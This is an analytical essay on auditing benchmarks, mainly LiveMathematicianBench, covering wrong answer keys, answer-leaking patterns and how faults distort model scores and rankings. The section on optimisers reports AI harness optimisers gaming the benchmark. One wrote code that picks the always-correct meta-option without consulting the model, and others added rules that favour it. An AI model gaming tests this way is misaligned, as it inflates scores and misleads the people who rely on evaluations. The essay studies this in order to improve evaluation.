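A revised version of the paper adds the condition that t is greater than d. It handles the other case separately, proving that a knot that can be drawn without crossings has t no greater than d. *On the crossing number of knots and links on surfaces in 3-manifolds* (Ito, June 2026) also quotes the bound with the condition. The item, published in April, omits the condition.

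Adding the condition to the question would repair the item. The trefoil on a sphere still rules out B and E. The table no longer rules out D, because t = d in the two cases where D fails, but a knot made of two trefoils tied one after the other in the same loop does. This knot has t = 2. On a torus, where d = 1, the first trefoil can wind around without crossings and the second needs three, so c is at most 3, while D would require four.

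#### Which review should have caught it

Checking theorem fidelity could not have caught this fault, because the item agrees with the version of the paper it came from. Checking answer uniqueness could have caught it, but only if the reviewer was willing to doubt the theorem. A reviewer who took the theorem as given, as the builders do in their cubic fields example, would have had no reason to try the plain loop.

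A knot theorist could test the theorem's smallest cases in about a minute. A mathematician from another field might first need half an hour to learn what the tunnel number and the deficiency are. Fully verifying the theorem would take much longer, but testing the smallest cases is quick enough to do for all 177 items and would sometimes catch a false theorem in the source.

### Why three in thirteen is not an error rate

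Two more of the printed items look doubtful. Example 2, about sets of whole numbers, has a theorem with the exponent c − o(1), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero. Option B, supposedly false, has c + o(1) instead. By the usual convention, o(1) may be positive or negative, so the two statements are equivalent. In Example 5, about families of groups, the question defines only "McDuff superrigid in the strongest sense". Option B uses that phrase, while the keyed answer uses only "McDuff superrigid", so a solver who follows the definition has good reason to choose B.

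The three faults found in thirteen items (23 percent) do not give an estimate of the benchmark's error rate, because He and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate their categories and did not draw them at random. Also, only these three items were checked closely, because something about them looked wrong. The faults affect the answer keys differently. Example 13 has a correct key, the key of Example 6 depends on how the reader interprets the word "one", and only Example 9 has a key that is plainly false.

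## Faults that appear only across items

One item can reveal the answer to another, even if each is sound on its own. Suppose one item asks for the strongest statement about n³ − n, with "divisible by 6" as its key, and another begins "Since 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n". A reviewer who reads either item alone finds nothing wrong, but a solver who sees both can find the first item's answer in the second.

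The reviews and hand checks described so far examine one item at a time, so they miss faults that appear only across the whole set. A set may contain a pattern that gives away answers, test the same fact several times, or cover one part of its subject much more than another. In LiveMathematicianBench, a single pattern gives away nearly half the answers.

### The option that is always correct

The pipeline inserts the meta-option (that a stronger result can be proven) only in place of the correct statement, so the meta-option is the key in all 85 items that contain it.

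A solver who knows this can answer those items without doing any mathematics. Choosing the meta-option whenever it appears gets 85 items right, and guessing on the other 92 gets about 18 more.

| Strategy | Ordinary items right (of 92) | Meta-option items right (of 85) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess every item | 18 | 17 | 20% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro-preview, as published | 62 | 15 | 43.5% |
| Choose the meta-option if present, otherwise guess | 18 | 85 | 58% |
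| Choose the meta-option if present, otherwise answer as Gemini did | 62 | 85 | 83% |

Even if every guess were wrong, the rule would score 48 percent (85 of 177), beating Gemini's 43.5 percent, the best score in the first published results. The meta-option was added to block shortcuts.

The pattern did not inflate the scores that He and colleagues published. The models had no feedback on their answers, and most got the meta-option items right no more often than chance. But the pattern does make those scores hard to interpret. He and colleagues conclude from the low scores on these items that models rely heavily on testing the options one by one, though the models may also have been reluctant to choose an option that makes no mathematical claim of its own.

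GPT-5.4 got 30.6 percent of the meta-option items right and Gemini 17.6 percent, but GPT-5.4 may have scored higher only because it picks that option more often. The benchmark cannot rule this out, because it has no item in which choosing the meta-option is a mistake. It measures something like a reviewer's detection rate without the false-alarm rate.

Adding items in which the meta-option is wrong would solve this, but such items are hard to write. If the correct theorem is among the options, the meta-option is wrong only if nothing stronger can be proven. Even "6 divides n³ − n for every n" has a stronger version, which adds that 24 divides n³ − n when n is odd. Restoring the original statement as the key in all 85 items would be simpler, although some might then be too easy to pass the hardness filter.

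### How optimisers found the rule

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that try to raise a model's score by editing its harness (the prompts, written instructions, tools and code around it) instead of retraining the model. In each cycle, the model attempts the same set of search questions, then an AI agent reads the results and proposes changes to the harness.

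The team ran three such programs on a benchmark they call LiveMath. The meta-option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was correct every time, and all three programs made edits that favored it. Meta-Harness, which edits code, wrote a function that looks for the meta-option's wording and returns that option without calling the model. SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions, made the meta-option the "working default". AHE, which can edit prompts and tools, added an instruction to choose it if a stronger true statement exists.

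The paper cites the olympiad forum benchmark from ICML 2025 as the source of LiveMath, but the questions evidently come from LiveMathematicianBench. The recurring option has the same wording in both, and the three parts of 35, 18 and 124 questions add up to 177. Jin and colleagues name LiveMathematicianBench in their December 2026 paper. They use parts of the same sizes and also find 53 meta-option items among the 124.

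Ding and colleagues measured how much of each gain came from shortcuts by disabling the ones they had detected and retesting the otherwise unchanged harness. They attribute the drop in score to overfitting, which here means exploiting peculiarities of the benchmark. Overfitting accounted for 57 to 100 percent of the gain in the seven LiveMath experiments. The average was 54 percent across all 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, which covered four benchmarks.

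These figures are meant as lower limits, because undetected shortcuts stay in place. However, some of the disabled instructions may have been legitimate. AHE's instruction, as printed, mostly explains what the meta-option means, and a model could follow it by doing the mathematics. Ding and colleagues still count AHE's entire gain of 48.6 percentage points as overfitting.

The result for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, is less ambiguous. With the harness that Meta-Harness wrote for it, the model correctly answered all 53 meta-option items in the test part but only 22 of the other 71. Its total of 60 percent is well above Gemini-3.1-pro-preview's score on the full set.

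Jin and colleagues also report the two formats separately in their test of instructions that Qwen3.5-9B had distilled from its own successes and failures. The instructions raised its accuracy on the meta-option items from 11.2 to 71.5 percent and lowered it on the others from 52.7 to 43.7 percent. Its overall score rose from about 35 to 56 percent, which could easily be mistaken for a large improvement in mathematical reasoning. With the same instructions, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 gained 6.6 points on the meta-option items and lost 4.9 on the others. Its overall score hardly changed because there are fewer meta-option items.

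### Why testing on new questions did not expose it

Testing on questions that the optimiser has not seen, the usual protection against overfitting, doesn't work if those questions contain the same pattern. Jin and colleagues kept new instructions only if they did better than the old ones on ten separate questions. The instructions with the shortcut passed, with eight correct answers compared with three. Ding and colleagues chose the harness by its score on a separate validation split, which raised the average LiveMath test score by only 0.8 points.

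In *SkillBoost*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a method designed to prevent overfitting. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on LiveMathematicianBench from 28.6 to 76.0 percent. They treat a test score close to the training score as a sign that the instructions did not overfit, and the test score was 1.7 points higher than the training score.

That comparison is a poor test for a shortcut that works in both parts. In the division that Ding and colleagues used, choosing the meta-option and otherwise guessing would score about 68 percent on the search questions and 54 percent on the test questions. The scores differ only because the meta-option happens to be more common among the search questions. If it were equally common in both parts, there would be no gap.

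It is unclear whether SkillBoost's instructions contain the rule. A model that always chose the meta-option would need to get only 54 percent of the ordinary items right to reach 76 percent on the full set. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 scored 31.2 and 44.8 percent with the same instructions, and an explicit rule should have raised both scores above 58 percent. Both models also did better with these instructions than with human-written ones on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, so the instructions probably contain some useful general advice. Separate scores for the two formats would show how much of Claude's gain came from the meta-option.

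*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports more varied tests, which renamed symbols, reordered the options, added irrelevant text and changed the required answer format. Gemini 3.1 Pro, using instructions it had developed on LiveMathematicianBench, kept a gain of 16 to 24 points in all of them. The meta-option remains the correct answer after each change, so a shortcut based on it would still work.

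They report that all three of their models developed instructions that deal with "the recurring meta-option", and describe this as part of comparing the options as theorems. Such instructions do not always help, since GPT-5.5's score on the 106 test questions fell from 49.1 to 42.5 percent.

### A possible pattern in the ordinary items

The pipeline's distractors may give away other answers. A distractor often differs from the key in only one detail, so each detail of the key tends to appear in most of the options.

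In the knot item (Example 9), three of the five options contain 2(t − d), and three end in + 1. Only the keyed answer, 2(t − d) + 1, has both features. A solver who knows no topology could pick it for that reason and earn the point, even though the statement is false.

Example 3, which concerns the areas of a family of surfaces, works the same way. Four options cover the whole family, four give a lower bound, and three include the condition that equality holds exactly for a surface called the Clifford torus. Again, only the key has all three features.

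A reviewer would probably approve of these distractors, because small changes make them plausible. Two examples are too few to show how often the correct answer can be found by picking the option whose wording is most similar to the other four. A program could apply this rule to all 92 ordinary items and check whether it scores well above the 20 percent expected by chance.

### Checks that compare items

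Builders can find most such patterns with a few simple programs. One program lists every wording that recurs among the options, how often it appears and how often it is the key. If the key were equally likely to be any of the five options, the chance of a wording being correct 21 times out of 21 would be about 2 in a thousand trillion, and the chance of five out of five would be 1 in 3,125.

The same table can cover other features, such as an option's length or position. For LiveMathematicianBench, it would show that the pipeline stores every key as option A, which matters to anyone who uses the stored items without shuffling the options.

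An answer-only baseline can detect patterns that nobody thought to count. The builder trains a simple classifier on the options and keys of half the items, without the questions, and tests it on the other half. If the classifier does much better than chance, something in the options gives away the answers.

The classifier has to learn from the answer keys, because an untrained model shown only the options could easily miss the meta-option pattern. Qwen3.5-9B got only 11.2 percent of those items right before it had any feedback. LiveMathematicianBench's stem-only filter hides the options, so it can't detect the pattern either. The hardness filter may even have made the meta-option more common, since models tend to fail those items.

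A duplicate search compares every item with every other. A set of 177 items has 15,576 pairs, which a program can rank by similarity so that people need to read only the closest ones. The search should also compare each question with the answer keys of other items, to catch cases like the two questions about n³ − n. LiveMathematicianBench takes at most one theorem from each paper, which prevents most repetition. But its pipeline sometimes extracts an older theorem that a paper quotes, as it did with Nešetřil and Rödl's, and two papers may quote the same theorem.

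A coverage table shows how many items have each combination of features, such as logical category, mathematical field, month and answer format. He et al. publish counts by category and month, and compare models' scores across categories. Those comparisons could mislead if the meta-option is more common in some categories than in others.

Suppose that 20 percent of the items in one category have the meta-option, compared with 80 percent in another. If Gemini's accuracy on each format were the same in both categories as it is overall, it would score 57 percent in the first category and 28 percent in the second. Gemini would seem to be worse at the second category's type of logic, even though the difference came entirely from the answer format. A table of categories by format would reveal the imbalance.

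### Why a larger spot check would not help

Reviewers who check items one at a time can correctly pass every meta-option item if its key is true and its distractors are sound. The pattern across these items does not raise the per-item error rate, so a larger sample bounds that rate more tightly but gives no information about the pattern. The pattern remained in LiveMathematicianBench even though its reviewers read all 177 released items.

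The reviewers' four criteria all apply to a single item, so none of them requires comparing answers across items. Comparing the answers to only ten randomly drawn items would have been enough to raise suspicion, since about five of them would contain the meta-option.

Sampling is even less suited to finding duplicates, because both items have to be in the sample. A random sample of 10 items from 177 would include both members of a given pair only 0.3 percent of the time. If reviewers read half the set, they would have about a one in four chance of seeing both, and would still have to remember the first when they reached the second.

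## What an audit result means for scores and rankings

How many points a model loses to faulty answer keys depends on how good the model is and on how often its answers happen to match those keys. An error rate of 5 percent therefore does not lower every model's score by 5 points.

### From an error rate to a score

Call the share of items with a faulty key e, the model's score on the sound items s, and the share of faulty keys that the model matches g. Then:

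observed score = (1 − e) × s + e × g

The table applies this to four models when 5 percent of the keys are wrong and each model matches a tenth of those.

| Score on sound items | Observed score | Points lost | Share of observed failures that fall on faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29.0% | 1.0 | 6% |
| 60% | 57.5% | 2.5 | 11% |
| 95% | 90.8% | 4.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 94.6% | 4.5 | 83% |

Wrong keys have little effect on the weakest model's score, because it fails most items anyway, but they account for most of the strongest model's observed failures. Even a perfect model would score only 95.5 percent. The two strongest models fail 5 percent and 1 percent of the sound items, a fivefold difference, but their observed failure rates differ only by a factor of 1.7.

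A reader who knows the share of wrong keys (e) but not how often the model's answers match them (g) can still bound the true score, because g must lie between 0 and 1. If 5 percent of the keys are wrong, a model with an observed score of 43.5 percent scored between 40.5 and 45.8 percent on the sound items. The true score is usually in the upper part of the range, because a model that reasons well seldom gives the same wrong answer as the key.

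### A lead of three items

On LiveMathematicianBench, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview was marked correct on 77 of 177 items (43.5 percent) and GPT-5.4 on 74 (41.8 percent). Suppose three answer keys are wrong, and Gemini matched all three while GPT-5.4 matched none. If the builders delete those items, the models tie at 74. If GPT-5.4 gave the right answers, correcting just two of the keys would put it ahead by 76 to 75. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of faults could read all 177 items and report no faults even though three keys are wrong.

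But that is the worst case. Faults that favour neither model tend to cancel out. If nine keys (5 percent) were wrong and each model had an independent 10 percent chance of matching each one, deleting the nine items would close a gap of three about 2 percent of the time. Correcting the keys instead is more likely to close the gap, because the models can gain points as well as lose them. If each model also had an independent 45 percent chance of matching each corrected key, the gap would close or reverse about 18 percent of the time.

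Ordinary sampling error is a bigger problem for this ranking. The 177 theorems are a sample of those the pipeline could have used, and another batch would give somewhat different scores even if every key were right. The standard error of Gemini's score, which measures this variation, is √(0.435 × 0.565 / 177), or 3.7 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the two models.

Because both models answered the same items, a fairer comparison uses only the items that exactly one of them got right. There must be at least 25 of these, since Gemini leads by 14 on the ordinary items and GPT-5.4 leads by 11 on those with the meta-option. If there are exactly 25, they split 14 to 11. A fair coin tossed 25 times gives a split at least that uneven 69 percent of the time, and the evidence for a real difference is weaker if there are more than 25. Even at this minimum level of disagreement, and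 however carefully the keys were checked, the benchmark would need about 1,900 items before a gap of 1.7 points exceeded the usual 95 percent margin of error.

#### Categories and months

In a category of ten items, each item is worth 10 percentage points. A model that gets four right scores 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 74 percent. If two models each solve 40 percent of such items on average, and their results are independent, their scores would differ by 20 points or more about half the time.

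Wrong keys add to the noise. With a 5 percent error rate, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten keys is wrong. Correcting a single key can change the gap between two models by 20 points.

He et al. pool categories with fewer than ten items in their chart of scores. This is sensible, but a score from a category of 12 is hardly more reliable. They find Gemini particularly competitive on equivalences and classifications, and GPT-5.4 stronger on implications, universal statements and inequalities. GPT-5.4's advantage is based on more data because those kinds of item are more common.

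They also report that several models did best on the items from January 2026 and worse on those from February. If the four months contributed equally, each month had about 44 items, and each monthly score had a standard error of about 7.5 points. Sampling error alone could then easily produce swings of 10 points from one month to the next.

### Faults that favour one model

Adding items to a benchmark reduces sampling error but does not remove bias in the answer keys. Suppose 5 percent of the keys are wrong, and models A and B both solve 60 percent of the items with correct keys. Model A wrote the keys and repeats 60 percent of its own mistakes when tested, while B matches only 10 percent of the wrong keys. A then scores 60.0 percent and B scores 57.5 percent.

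This false lead of 2.5 points equals e times the difference in g, so it doesn't depend on the number of items. With 10,000 items, the standard error of each score would be about half a point, and A's lead would look conclusive.

A model that judges the items can gain the same advantage. If it discards items whose keys it disagrees with, most of the wrong keys that remain are ones it agrees with. A model used as the hardness filter is at a disadvantage, because the filter keeps only items that it failed. If LiveMathematicianBench's unnamed calibration model was a version of Gemini or GPT-5.4, the comparison between the two was biased against that model.

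Training data can also favour a model. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model repairs real software and hidden tests check whether the repair works. Three experts independently reviewed each task before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent), so at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark is faulty.

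Some of the hidden tests require a detail that the task description never mentions. In one task, the tests need a parameter called "edit_only". A model would have little chance of choosing that name from the description alone, but GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best published score had gained in the previous six months, when it rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. On tasks like these, g measures how much of the answer was in a model's training data.

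### What happened to scores after corrections

MMLU-Redux (2024), an early correction, rechecked questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It estimated that about 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contained an error. It found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions it checked, so a model's virology score meant very little.

In February 2025, Vendrow and colleagues published cleaned versions of fifteen benchmarks that many researchers considered solved, having searched them for faults. On GSM8K, for example, the leading models had levelled off at about 95 percent, and people often blamed the remaining failures on bad questions. They were partly right, since faults in the questions or answer keys caused more than half of the models' failures in most of the fifteen benchmarks.

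Models still made real errors on the cleaned benchmarks, and on most of them no model answered every question correctly. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time.

Vendrow and colleagues found that the share of faulty questions in four of the original benchmarks, including GSM8K, exceeded the reported error rates of leading models. Under the formula, this is possible only if the models' answers matched some of the faulty answer keys. The models may have seen those answers in training or interpreted ambiguous questions as their authors did.

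Corrections can also change the gaps between models without changing their order. On Humanity's Last Exam, the scores before and after correction imply that fixing the faulty questions raises Gemini 3 Pro from 40.4 to about 48 percent and GPT-5.2 from 33.4 to about 43 percent. Gemini stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 7 points to about 5.

#### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best model had passed 80.3 percent of the tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach that score.

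This is partly because some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete repairs, which offsets some of the points models lose to overly strict tests.

The share of tasks counted as broken also depends on the criteria. OpenAI's automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 27.4 percent of the tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers counted 34.1 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. A task can have lenient tests and still be solvable. Without the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers flagged for lenient tests, OpenAI's two figures fall to 23.3 and 24.7 percent, close to the top of the other audit's range.

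#### The FrontierMath revision

FrontierMath is a rare case in which the builders published an early spot check and later carried out a much more thorough one. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before release, and reviewers then rechecked a random subsample. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that about 1 in 20 of the rechecked problems had an error that needed correcting. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7 percent and put the known uncorrected errors at 2 percent.

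The later count was 42 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which describes the revision of June 2026.

Bad luck in sampling cannot explain the difference. Even if the second reviewers had read only 20 problems and found one fault, a random sample of that size would contain at most one fault only about three times in 10,000 if 42 percent of the problems were faulty. Epoch's addition of 50 exceptionally hard problems (Tier 4) after the first estimate does not explain it either, because the revision affected 128 of the other 300 problems (Tiers 1 to 3), or 43 percent.

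The early reviewers must therefore have missed most of the faults or counted fewer things as faults. If the criteria were the same, they caught roughly one fault in eight, a lower share than the medical journals' reviewers did. Epoch describes the errors as small but critical, which suggests that many were easy to overlook.

The low estimate affected at least one published conclusion. In October 2025, Epoch counted 165 problems that some model had solved at least once, or 57 percent of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. It guessed that unlimited repeated attempts would raise this to at most 70 percent. It then allowed 10 percent for faulty problems, which it considered conservative, and concluded that about 20 percent of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time.

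With an error rate of 43 percent, faulty problems alone could account for all 125 that no model had solved. The actual overlap between faulty and unsolved problems is probably smaller, because an error in a problem does not always change its answer.

The revision raised scores for every model. In April 2026, OpenAI reported old-version results for six models, including 51.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 36.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Tiers 1 to 3. Claude Fable 5 reached 87 percent on the new version, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Fable 5 is a newer model, so the correction explains only part of the increase.

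The formula gives a rough idea of how large that part could be. FrontierMath's answers are large numbers or complicated expressions that a model has less than a 1 percent chance of guessing, so g should be close to zero. If the 43 percent of problems that were faulty all had wrong keys, no model could have scored much above 57 percent, and GPT-5.5's 51.7 percent would mean it solved about 90 percent of the sound problems. If some of the faults did not affect the answer, the true figure is lower.

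Epoch also found that the models' rankings were similar on both versions. The formula predicts this when g is near zero for every model, because the faults then reduce every score by about the same factor, which narrows the gaps without changing the order. GPT-5.5's lead of 14.8 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro on the old version could correspond to a lead of up to 26 points on the sound problems.

Rankings that are similar overall can still differ in the details. On the old Tier 4, GPT-5.5 Pro led GPT-5.5 by two problems (39.6 to 35.4 percent), and the revision corrected or removed 19 problems in that tier.

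### Which claims an audit can support

How accurate an audit needs to be depends on what the scores are supposed to show. For example, FrontierMath's early spot check greatly overstated the benchmark's quality, but some conclusions from the old scores still held.

| Claim | Example from LiveMathematicianBench | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| A broad level or trend | In April 2026, the best model was well short of 90 percent on the ordinary items | Wrong keys in about a quarter of those items |
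| A ranking | Gemini was better than GPT-5.4 | Two or three unfavourable keys, or sampling error |
| A category profile | One model was better at a type of logic with ten items | One wrong key, or sampling error |
| Evidence from one item | Models could not solve a particular problem | Any fault in that item |

A mediocre audit is enough to support the first claim. Gemini scored 67.4 percent on the 92 ordinary items. For its true score to be 90 percent, about 23 of those keys would have to be wrong, with Gemini matching none of them. A full review would probably expose a problem that large, even with a modest detection rate. Similarly, the best score on the old FrontierMath rose from less than 2 percent in November 2024 to over 50 percent in April 2026. Faulty keys that are nearly impossible to guess would have made that rise smaller.

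Supporting a ranking requires a low error rate and a lead larger than the sampling error. The audit should also show that the faults do not favour one of the models, for example by recording which models matched each faulty key. Supporting a category profile requires a low enough error rate and enough items in every category that the claim mentions. A low average across categories does not establish this, as the virology questions show.

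An audit of a sample provides little evidence about any one item, especially if someone picked that item because models fail it. Picking items this way selects for wrong answer keys, just as a hardness filter does. Anyone who cites such an item as evidence of a weakness in AI models should have its key checked independently first.

### What an audit report should state

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmark validity, recommends that builders compare models with statistical methods, analyse errors and justify the claim that a benchmark measures what it is meant to. Readers also need enough information to judge the audit itself. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched a series of public benchmark reviews, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

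A useful audit report would state:

- the set that the reviewers sampled from, including its version, its size and any filters that came afterwards
- how they selected the cases, such as at random, in equal numbers from each category or because models had failed them
- how many outputs each stratum contained, how many the reviewers read and how many failed
- the criteria, with a rule for borderline cases and a note on whether the reviewers took the source as true
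- how many people judged each case, what they specialise in, whether they saw a model's verdict first and how often they disagreed
- how long they spent on a typical case, and what they did not try to check
- whether the builders removed, repaired or kept the failures, and which version the published scores come from

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers formed their own opinions before seeing the automatic analysis and passed disagreements on for further review. The report also compares their verdicts with those of the automated pipeline.

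The published account describes no human check of the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so 34.1 percent is probably too low an estimate of the share of broken tasks. If one in ten of those 445 is also broken, the share rises to about 40 percent. Reviewing a random 59 of them and finding no faults would have shown that their error rate was probably no higher than about 5 percent.

Few benchmark builders report how long reviewers spent checking items, although this helps readers judge how many faults the reviewers could have missed. The builders of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks for AI agents, reported that people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, but still warned that the benchmark might have flaws. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how well each task's tests covered its requirements. The model rated 15 tasks 3 or lower out of 5, and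 Gabor judged that tasks with such ratings had real problems.

Builders can also publish every model's answer to every item, so that anyone can recalculate the scores without rerunning the models when someone finds a wrong key. Changing the key for the knot item in LiveMathematicianBench from A to C would move any model's score by at most 0.6 points, but readers need the individual answers to see which models gain or lose.
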